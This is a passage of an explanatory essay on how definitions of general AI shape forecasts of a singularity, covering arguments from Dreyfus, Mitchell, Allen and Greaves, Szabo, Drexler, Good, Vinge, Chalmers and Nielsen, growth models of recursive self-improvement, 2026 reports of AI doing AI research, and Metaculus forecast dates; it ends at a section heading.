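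According to Mind Matters' *Are We on the Cusp of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)?* (2020), Goertzel believed that research was about to shift from specialized systems to general ones, and that deep neural networks would stop advancing fairly soon. The shift happened, but deep neural networks produced it, and his prediction about them was wrong. "Fairly soon" is vague, but six years have passed, and OpenAI's models more than doubled their score on Hendrycks and colleagues' list of abilities between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

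The NESS (2024), a skeptics' site, reports that Goertzel still believes LLMs and other narrow AI are not themselves on a path to AGI, but thinks their rapid growth shows how fast the technology is moving. The site's reviewer was unconvinced because rapid growth in one area of technology does not establish a general rule. The objection is sound. If LLMs are not on the path to AGI, their progress is about as relevant to it as progress in batteries, which might help but wouldn't tell us when to expect AGI. Goertzel could still be right that strong AI needs something more than an LLM, perhaps lasting memory, but his classification of LLMs as narrow AI is harder to defend.

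### Dreyfus and Mitchell: the monkey and the moon

In the 1960s, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel noticed that AI researchers kept treating early successes as first steps toward an end they could already predict. He called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus adopted. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

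A monkey that climbs a 20-meter tree gets 20 meters closer to the moon, which is roughly 384 million meters away, and a taller tree would get it closer still. But no tree reaches the moon, and skill at climbing doesn't help anyone build a rocket. Similarly, a rising score on a narrow benchmark can mislead people about progress toward strong AI if the method has a ceiling.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists the belief that progress on narrow tools is progress toward strong AI as the first of four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. Mitchell's examples of supposed first steps were Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thought the unexpected obstacle had always been common sense. The expert systems of the 1980s followed rules written by human specialists, and they failed in new situations because the specialists also relied on everyday knowledge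 that nobody had thought to include. Deep neural networks, by contrast, often learn shortcuts. For example, a network might identify cows by the grass around them and then miss a cow on a beach.

Deep Blue and HMM speech recognizers support her argument. Deep Blue's successors became much better at chess but gained no other abilities as a result. GPT-3 doesn't support it, because today's leading LLMs come from the same line of work. They have the same basic task of predicting the next token, with more computation and data, and further training afterwards. GPT-3 was therefore a step toward systems with much broader abilities, whatever strong AI eventually requires.

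It is still a fallacy to infer from one success that the same approach will reach the goal, even if it sometimes does. Mitchell noted in 2021 that researchers disagreed about whether more layers and more training data would be enough or something fundamental was missing. Dreyfus went further in 2012, writing that there was no reason to think AI was making progress or was even possible. LLMs have not shown him to be wrong if he meant machines with minds, but his claim now looks wrong if he meant machines with broad abilities.

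Whether an improvement carries over to tasks that nobody prepared the system for is a better test of progress toward strong AI than the size of the improvement. Searching more chess positions per second makes a computer better only at chess. Training a larger network on more text tends to improve its translation, arithmetic and programming together, because the text contains examples of all three. In 2020, this test would already have given different results for GPT-3 and the chess computer Deep Blue, because GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt.

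The test doesn't show how far the improvement will go. Astra did far better on expert-level mathematics than on business processes, which suggests that Mitchell was right to warn against her second fallacy, the belief that what people find hard will also be hard for machines. The AI manager that fell behind on a shop's rent also seems to have lacked something like common sense. But Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that the obstacle is less serious than it looked in 2021.

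### Allen and Greaves: the complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, disputed a different part of Kurzweil's argument in 2011. They accepted that hardware would keep improving but thought software would lag because it depends on understanding intelligence. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. To match a human, a machine needs the right software as well as fast enough hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the necessary understanding would require a massive acceleration of science, so they didn't expect human-level AI by 2045.

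They call the obstacle the "complexity brake". In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they argue that understanding the brain's structure is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation among neurons. If every answer raises two new questions, faster computers and better scanners won't necessarily bring us closer to a full understanding of the brain.

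They also thought that narrow AI could not make up the difference. Allen wrote that systems like Watson remain "brittle", are rigidly limited by their internal assumptions, and give nonsensical answers outside their specific areas.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read the book he was criticizing, since he cited only an essay from 2001. His more substantial answer, developed in *How to Create a Mind*, is that the brain's design is much simpler than it looks. He estimates that the genome's description of the brain compresses to 30 to 100 million bytes. Divided among 300 million modules, even the higher figure leaves less than three bits for each. That is too little to specify every module separately, so the genome must contain something more like a recipe for one module and instructions to repeat it.

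The arithmetic is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the recipe is easy to find or understand. A short program can behave in ways nobody can predict, and an adult brain also contains what it has learned since birth. An engineer can describe the transformer, the design used in LLMs, in a few pages, but researchers who have looked inside trained transformers still disagree about how they predict the signals of a simple HMM.

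Kurzweil replied that people, like Watson, give nonsensical answers outside their specialties, and that Watson's "specific areas" included all of Wikipedia, which is hardly a narrow focus. This confuses subjects with tasks. Watson could answer quiz questions about many subjects, including opera and chemistry, but it still only answered quiz questions. Allen described Watson more accurately, although Kurzweil was right to see promise in a system that got its knowledge by processing text, without people having to enter each fact.

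Kurzweil and Allen and Greaves all assumed that strong AI would depend on understanding the brain, and later events have weakened that assumption. Kurzweil expected strong AI to come from recreating the brain's methods, while Allen and Greaves doubted it would come soon because those methods were so hard to understand. LLM developers instead built networks from scratch and let training find most of the details. The complexity brake may well be real, and it may be slowing neuroscientists now, but it has not had the same effect on LLM developers, who can build a network without knowing how the finished product works. It could still matter if LLMs' remaining weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory, turn out to need a better theory of cognition.

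### Szabo: specialists would win in the market

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar, thinks the debate wrongly focuses on general intelligence rather than specialized machines. In a blog post on the singularity, he observed that people have been putting human intelligence into machines piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic and later adding logic, accounting and typesetting. Each skill had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence in general never did. He expected AI to remain specialized because a modern economy depends on an extreme division of labor. Even if a general intelligence were possible, he wrote, specialized machines would "soundly beat it in the marketplace."

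The economics are easy to set out. Suppose a specialized system costs F to develop and c each time someone uses it, while a general system needs no extra development for the job but costs g per use. The specialist is cheaper if the number of uses, n, is large enough:

n > F / (g − c)

If a specialist system costs $1 million to develop and 1 cent per use, while a general system costs 11 cents per use, the specialist becomes cheaper overall after 10 million uses. Speech detection on phones easily passes that number, but rewriting one landlord's letter in plainer language never will. An economy contains a few tasks that people do billions of times and an enormous number that come up rarely, so Szabo's argument applies much better to the common tasks than to the rare ones.

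It also depends on quality, and the record is mixed. The most accurate speech recognizer on the public ranking uses an LLM, but specialized ones come close, and researchers still build dedicated gene finders such as Tiberius. Specialized tools have survived, but they have not driven general systems out of the market, and companies now pay for LLMs to do many jobs that once seemed to need separate software.

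Szabo also doubted that better narrow tools would lead to strong AI because he thought machine learning works only where people can simulate the environment accurately, as they can with electric circuits, and most of the world is too complicated to simulate. He thought computers couldn't learn much from written knowledge either, because text such as Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to them. Pretraining avoided the need for simulation by training models on text people had already written, and the range of skills it produced is strong evidence against his claim about written knowledge.

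He also noted that programmers spend most of their time on user interfaces and on getting data into the right form, because people and computers exchange information so badly. He meant this as a limit on AI, but it also favors general systems. A business with 50 specialized programs has to connect them and teach its staff to use them. A general system that accepts ordinary language can avoid much of that work, even if it does each job slightly worse.

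### Drexler: general ability without a general agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, agrees that specialists could be enough but doesn't expect them to stay few or simple. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. One might translate documents, another design a bridge, and another check the design. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could expand to cover nearly any job. It wouldn't need to include a single agent that pursues its own goals across all those jobs.

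This position is stronger than Szabo's because it addresses the landlord's letter. If developing a new service becomes cheap enough, even a rare job can have its own specialized service. The position also separates a wide range of abilities from a single persistent agent that has them all, two ideas that people often combine when they picture strong AI.

Current systems resemble Drexler's picture in some ways. LLMs use specialized programs through their harnesses, so specialized tools have remained useful alongside general models and even inside systems built around them. Developers also often divide a large job among several copies of a model with different instructions. An LLM that writes a program to search a maze is a small example of one service developing another.

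These systems also differ from what Drexler expected. The component that interprets the request, chooses the tools and writes new ones is usually a single broad model. That general ability came first and made the specialized tools easier to build, whereas Drexler expected the specialized tools to provide general ability collectively. He didn't claim that a broad model was impossible to build, so its existence doesn't refute him, but it does make his alternative seem less likely to be the path developers follow by default.

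His distinction between a wide range of abilities and a persistent agent has held up better. A company can use the same general-purpose LLM for separate, limited services, such as translating contracts in one department and checking invoices in another. Each service has its own instructions and permissions, and neither needs information about the other or a record of last week's work.

Such a collection would count as strong AI if it could build the services it lacked, and could do so for most of the jobs that people can learn. It would then match human ability, however many separate programs it contained. If people had to design the missing services, the generality would still lie with the programmers, as Goertzel argued about narrow AI.

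## Why forecasts of a singularity depend on the gap

A collection of AI services that could build whatever services it lacked would already be doing some of the work of AI researchers. Arguments for a technological singularity focus on that work. If machines did it better than people, each generation of machines might design a better one, and progress could soon become too fast for anyone to predict. How likely this seems depends on how general a machine must be to start the process, and on whether the forecaster means the same kind of machine throughout the argument.

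### Good's argument from design

I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, an article from 1965. It opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", which Good defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplies some steps that Good left out. The full argument runs as follows:

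1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person.
2. A better designer can design better machines, so it could design a more intelligent machine than any that people can design.
3. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it is one of the machines that people can design.
4. It could therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself.
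5. The new machine would be a better designer again, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Only the first step of Good's argument depends on the machine's generality. His definition covers every intellectual activity, so it includes machine design. The remaining steps would still follow if the definition left out poetry, tax law and military history, or even if the machine surpassed people only at AI research. Such a machine would be narrow AI, but it might then produce strong AI.

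AI research is a much broader job than playing chess. Researchers choose questions, write code, run experiments, and work out why a result looks wrong. A machine that did all of this better than people would need many different abilities, and nobody knows how many of them it could have and still be narrow in other ways.

### Vinge's and Chalmers's versions

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) put more weight on speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected more intelligent beings to outpace us similarly and to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

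Chalmers quotes a simple calculation from 1996 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Computing speed doubles after every two years of design work. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

By this calculation, speed would pass any limit within four years. Chalmers notes that the laws of physics rule this out. The speedup would probably stop much earlier, because the calculation holds only if every part of the job speeds up along with the designers. Designing a chip factory in half the time doesn't halve the time it takes to build.

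Vinge thought the greater intelligence could come from a machine alone, from large computer networks together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biology. He also thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. On this view, narrow tools could help produce a superhuman intelligence, with the person supplying the generality.

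Vinge was less careful to separate minds from abilities. He wrote about computers that would be "awake", and he thought we might never see a singularity if Searle was right. But Searle's argument doesn't limit what machines can do, and Chalmers avoids the problem by measuring intelligence only by behavior.

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He breaks the argument into three premises: there will be AI within centuries, AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that. He allows that a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the process.

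Good's argument starts with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, so it doesn't explain the step from AI to AI+. An AI with the abilities of an average person couldn't do AI research, and so couldn't improve itself as Good's machine could. For this step, Chalmers relies on people improving the method that produced the first AI. If that method was machine learning, they could improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Brain emulation is less promising, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

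From AI+ onward, the argument depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, then after 50 generations the machines are about 117 times as intelligent as the first one (1.1⁵⁰). Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, in which a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said it would, but none reaches 1.22 times the starting level.

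Chalmers restates the argument for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single thing. His version needs only an ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at building systems with more of that ability. He adds that this process could in principle start with a system well below human level overall, though he doesn't find it obvious that any such system exists. Good's argument also allows this narrow start.

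### McDermott's criticism of Kurzweil

According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, Kurzweil forecast a singularity around 2045, largely by extending trends in computing hardware and guessing how much computation would greatly disrupt society. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second by the early 2030s. At that price, $100 billion would buy 10²⁵.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Kurzweil's idea that AI systems would bring about a singularity by repeatedly improving themselves. Goertzel rejected McDermott's arguments in his reply, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*.

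McDermott at least challenged the right step. We can use a hardware trend to estimate how much computation a given sum will buy, but not how much better the next design will be. If gains shrink as they do in Chalmers's second example, cheaper chips only let the machines reach the same limit sooner.

### Nielsen's formula

The physicist Michael Nielsen offered a way to combine these doubts into one estimate. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, divides Vinge's forecast into three events:

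- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they are far more intelligent than people.
- C: this transforms the world so much that it becomes unrecognizable.

The probability of the singularity is then:

p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

As before, the vertical bar means "given". The formula works because C can't happen without B, and B can't happen without A. Nielsen didn't argue for particular values, only for the ranges he thought a reasonable person might choose:

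| Position | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | Probability of a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sceptic | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Extreme enthusiast | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen excluded values such as 0.01 and 0.99 for A because they would require an understanding of human thought that he believed nobody had. People are also usually too sure of themselves. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were 100% certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time. Nielsen found the lowest figure the most striking, since even someone who is very sceptical at every step still arrives at a one in 500 chance of a singularity.

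His formula fits poorly if the loop starts with a narrow machine that is good only at AI research, because the loop would then produce human-level computers rather than begin with them. A forecaster who considered only whether people would build human-level computers, and what those computers would do next, could overlook this route and set the probability of a singularity too low.

### Changing the definition halfway

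Nielsen's event A is "at least human intelligence", which could mean the intelligence of an average adult or of the world's best researchers. Either meaning works in the formula, as long as the forecaster uses the same one in both p(A) and p(B|A).

Imagine 100 possible futures. In 90 of them, people build a machine that matches an average adult at most intellectual tasks. In 50 of those 90, they go on to build one that matches top experts at every part of AI research. In 27 of those 50, the expert machine sets off rapid self-improvement, and it doesn't happen in any other future. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two definitions fit together:

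| Meaning of A | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: an average adult | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Strong: top experts in AI research | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Weak for p(A), strong for p(B given A) | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.486 |

The first two rows give the same answer because they describe the same futures. The third gives a probability almost twice as high, without any new evidence, because it applies the expert machine's 54% chance to all 90 futures, including 40 in which nobody ever builds an expert machine. A sceptic can make the opposite mistake by combining the strong p(A) with the weak p(B|A), which gives only 0.15.

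This mistake is easy to make when the two numbers come from different people. Someone might read that AGI has arrived, as Brockman and Huang said in September 2026, and conclude that p(A) is now 1. But if GPT-6 Astra is enough for A, then p(B|A) must be the chance that systems like Astra will set off rapid self-improvement. We can't get that number from Good's argument, because the machine he describes surpasses every human at everything and Astra doesn't.

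The same thing can happen with B. METR (2026) reports that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI systems into AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without human help. Under the first meaning, B has certainly happened, since programmers at AI companies use AI to write code. It would be wrong to combine that certainty with the chance that Vinge's runaway process would transform the world.

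### The part of research that stays slow

If a machine can do only part of AI research, the remaining work limits how much it can speed up the whole. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 90 days of programming and analysis that AI can speed up and 10 days of other work that it can't. If the AI makes its part ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, so the research goes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI's part takes no time, the project still takes 10 days.

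In general, if AI speeds up a share f of the work by s times, the whole speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. It gives these results:

| Share of research sped up | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Better narrow tools mostly raise s, the speed-up on the work AI handles, while broader ability raises f, the share of the work it handles. Both help at first, but raising s alone soon adds little. An AI that handles half the work can never more than double the pace of research, however fast it does that half. Raising f from 90% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 10 times to 100 times. A narrow system could start to speed up research, but a hundredfold speed-up would require AI that can do nearly all of the work.

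*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses what might make up the slow part. AI may lack "taste", the judgment about which ideas are worth trying, in which case people would still have to provide it. Experiments also need chips. By one estimate the paper cites, 90% of the computing that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments, and only 10% went into final training runs. An AI with ten times as many ideas would still have to wait for the chips to test them. High-quality data could run short too.

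A similar limit applies to the software that AI improves. Suppose the cost of training a model is split evenly between two procedures, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that procedure's cost to zero, the total falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls. An observer could easily mistake the acceleration for the beginning of a singularity.

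The formula is too pessimistic because it treats the division of work as fixed. If thinking becomes much faster and experiments stay slow, researchers will presumably think harder about which experiments to run. AI may also take over more of the slow tasks as it improves. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation advances fast enough.

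### When each gain speeds up the next

Even if AI could do all of AI research, progress might not keep accelerating, because good ideas may get harder to find. Economists often describe this with a formula based on the work of Charles Jones:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A no longer stands for Nielsen's event. The symbols mean the following:

- A is the level of AI software. It doubles when researchers need only half as much computation to train a model with the same abilities.
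- dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- L is the amount of research effort.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the effort adds only 41%, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how quickly further progress gets harder as the software improves.
- c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

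Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

If research effort stays constant and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the software improves. Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips do more of it, so L might grow in proportion to A. Writing L as kA, where k is another constant, gives:

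growth rate = c × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A only if λ is greater than β. Some invented values show how much depends on this:

| λ | β | Effect on the growth rate each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Rises by 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Stays the same |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Falls by 13% |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, an infinite number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. Real software would reach some limit long before then, but the change could still be enormous. In the last case, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before, so progress slows and the expected explosion doesn't happen. AI does all the research in both cases, so Good overstated his case when he wrote "unquestionably".

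The constant c does not affect whether λ exceeds β. A laboratory that doubled c by organizing its work better would progress twice as fast but be no closer to a singularity. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It also finds that progress need not become self-amplifying at any particular level of capability. A system could pass that point before anyone noticed an acceleration. If so, waiting for a machine to meet some definition of AGI would be an unreliable way to tell whether self-amplifying progress had begun.

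Generality still matters, because L grows in proportion to A only if AI can do the whole job. If people or experiments slow the work so that L grows only with the square root of A, λ must be more than twice β for a singularity to occur.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but Cunningham and colleagues show that during steady growth, λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by that of the research effort. The loop passes the test if this ratio is above 1 and L keeps pace with A.

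Existing data on software progress can't settle whether the loop accelerates or fades out, because estimates vary widely. One puts progress at 2.5 times a year for pretraining at the largest scale, and another at 10 times a year for the whole training process. Research effort is also uncertain, but the staff of leading laboratories has grown by two or three times a year and the number of chips by about 3.3 times. Because these are compound growth rates, we divide the logarithm of software progress by the logarithm of growth in effort. If effort triples each year, the first estimate gives a ratio of about 0.83, so the loop fades out, and the second gives about 2.1, so it accelerates.

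The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with people who expect an explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), he argues that the idea rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that Chalmers's and Bostrom's defenses fail to overcome this problem. The formula supports part of his complaint, because a defender needs some reason to think that λ exceeds β, and Good's argument doesn't provide one. But a sceptic who is sure that the loop will fade also needs evidence about λ and β.

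Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* proposes one reason to expect a low λ. Adding more AI agents and computation to a problem leads to more loss and repetition, so progress should look more linear than exponential in retrospect. This seems plausible for a thousand copies of the same model, which may all try the same few ideas. Repetition would be less of a problem if developers found ways to make the copies explore different ideas.

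Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate for current systems, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that progress would keep accelerating on its own, with no growth in human labor or training compute, if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. Over ten points, research productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point and 4.0 at 15%.

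So the loop seems to have about three-fifths of the strength it would need. This is only partly reassuring, because Cunningham and colleagues also find ample evidence that the figure has been rising. Engineers may also overstate or understate how much a tool helps them. In METR's note, two of the researchers describe the calculation as very loose and meant as a first draft. They say the most uncertain link is how much progress in algorithms speeds up as models improve, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

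### AI doing AI research in 2026

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its LLM, Claude, "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, based on data for August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. People still supervised the work that Claude led, so the figure does not mean that Claude runs research on its own.

The 26% figure is also a share of the work rather than a measure of speed. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, by the formula for bottlenecks. The true speedup could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since the work Claude leads still takes time. A modest speedup would fit with Anthropic's finding that its pace of progress has not shown a sustained doubling. But the share rose from almost nothing in six months,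 so the August figure may soon be out of date.

OpenAI said in September, in *Research acceleration*, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI based this judgment on its own measurements. People still direct the system and set research priorities. According to Help Net Security, a person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

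The word "intern" is apt because someone else decides what an intern works on and checks the result. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that these parts of research might remain a bottleneck. Good's machine would also need to be better than people at choosing the problem. OpenAI's claim is good evidence that AI can do a growing share of research, but very weak evidence that it can do all of it.

Outside observers reacted cautiously to Anthropic's account of AI building AI. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article, reports that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize pointed to shortages of data and computing power, and that Miles Brundage said he was less convinced than some of his colleagues. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, saw some marketing in the account but also many sincere beliefs. Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from appearing close to a breakthrough, and they alone have most of the relevant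 data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for how much computing power the laboratories use to run AI systems as researchers.

Figures from one company could also leave out part of the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* points out that companies learn from one another's improvements, so the whole industry could become self-amplifying even if no single company did.

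### Whether the gains would spread beyond research

Nielsen's last factor, p(C|B), is the chance that rapid self-improvement transforms the world. If self-improvement starts with strong AI, the machines can already do most intellectual work, and each improvement makes them better at it. A narrow research system that improves itself might get better only at research.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms, which are all the loop needs, from the broad abilities that affect the economy. They think an acceleration might be confined to tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics. Progress elsewhere could be slower if there wasn't enough good data to learn from. Astra's results already look a little like this, since it did much better on mathematics than on business processes.

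Chalmers argued similarly in 2010 that we care about a singularity because of particular abilities, such as doing science, making weapons or bringing about peace, and that most of these don't amplify themselves. They would grow rapidly only if they were linked to an ability that does. He found such a link more plausible for science than for happiness. He added that the link could be indirect, because a research system that was bad at medicine might still design another that was good at it. The first system would be narrow even though its products were not. Specialized services like those Drexler described could spread the gains this way without any single general machine.

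Broad usefulness could in turn strengthen the loop. A company whose AI does valuable work can spend the revenue on more chips and data, which relieves some research bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues say this is already happening within individual companies. In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to a singularity within six years.

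That result is compatible with the estimate that the loop is still too weak, because Davidson and colleagues asked what would follow if AI did all software research, while Cunningham and colleagues estimated what today's tools contribute. A forecaster who started counting Davidson and colleagues' six years from today's tools would be changing the definition of AI partway through the forecast.

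## How the choice of definition changes forecast dates

In late October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website that tracks its users' accuracy, expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030. Both dates are medians, so the crowd put half of its probability before each date and half after. About 1,800 people had answered the first question and 1,900 the second, and many probably answered both. They all had the same news to go on, so most of the three-year gap must come from what each definition requires a system to do.

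### Two lists of tests

The weakly general machine has to pass four tests. Metaculus has hardly changed them since an earlier version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, which listed them as follows:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a prize for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person in a typed conversation;
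- score at least 90% on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, working from pictures of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

A single system has to do all of these tasks, each of which a typical college-educated person could do. The earlier version called such a machine "an artificial general intelligence", while Metaculus now calls nearly the same machine "weakly general". Some old forecasts of AGI therefore depend on a video game and a school mathematics test.

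The "general" machine must meet harder conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, which copies the Metaculus question for a prediction market, lists first a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to identify the machine. The other conditions on Metaculus are to answer exam questions in dozens of subjects with 90% accuracy on average, to solve job-interview programming problems, and to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions with a robot body. The model car condition alone rules out a system that can do every office job but can't control robot hands.

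Each question also requires someone to show that the machine can do these things. The earlier version of the weaker question requires a public demonstration or a credible statement from the developers. If a laboratory has a capable system but no interest in testing it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the question will resolve later than the date the system became capable.

The medians have also moved a good deal while the tests stayed the same. The figure for 2024 comes from Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), and Metaculus published the others on its lists of questions:

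| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | October 2026 | – | – |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 | 56 months |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 months |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 months |

Between June and October, the median forecast date for the general machine moved 27 months earlier. News can therefore shift a forecast date in four months almost as much as using a different list of tests does.

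The 357 forecasters on a third Metaculus question expect superintelligence 28 months after weakly general AI, which would be around January 2030. That is ten months before forecasters on the general AI question expect the first general AI. The mismatch may arise because adding medians is not strictly valid, or because the two groups of forecasters differ. The more likely reason is that the general AI question requires a system to build a model car, and few people think a superintelligence has to do that.

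### Which Turing test?

Both Metaculus lists include a Turing test, and so does Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast. According to AI Impacts, he claimed in *The Singularity Is Near* that a machine would be able to pass one by 2029. In 2002, he had bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $10,000 on the same forecast, with the winnings going to charity.

Under the terms they agreed, three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours per interview. The computer has to convince at least two of the judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

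In 2025 researchers ran a much shorter test, in which people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and to another person for five minutes and then guessed which was human. According to IEEE Spectrum, they picked the AI as the human 73% of the time. A machine can fairly be said to have passed the Turing test, but the result did not win Kurzweil his bet. A judge with two hours can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate something and check later whether it has remembered. The extra time makes the test much harder for current systems, which are weak at keeping track of things over long periods.

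In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked for separate dates for four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize, and going beyond human intelligence.

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last or at the same time as another milestone, but disagreed about the order of the other three. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine passing for human has to hide its superior abilities. Another expected the third-grade milestone to come first, since better language processing might let a program pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grader. Later developments have supported this second remark, which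 also applies to the SAT condition on Metaculus.

Goertzel and colleagues also describe two earlier polls. In 2006, researchers at another conference estimated when computers would "simulate every aspect of human intelligence"; 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". In 2007, 888 people answered an online survey about when AI would surpass human-level intelligence, and most expected human-level AI within about 50 years. Because 82% of the 2006 respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never", that poll is hard to reconcile with Goertzel and colleagues' view that all three surveys broadly agreed. The demanding phrase "every aspect" could explain the difference, but so could the respondents, since most of those in the 2006 poll did not work on AGI.

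### Every task or every occupation

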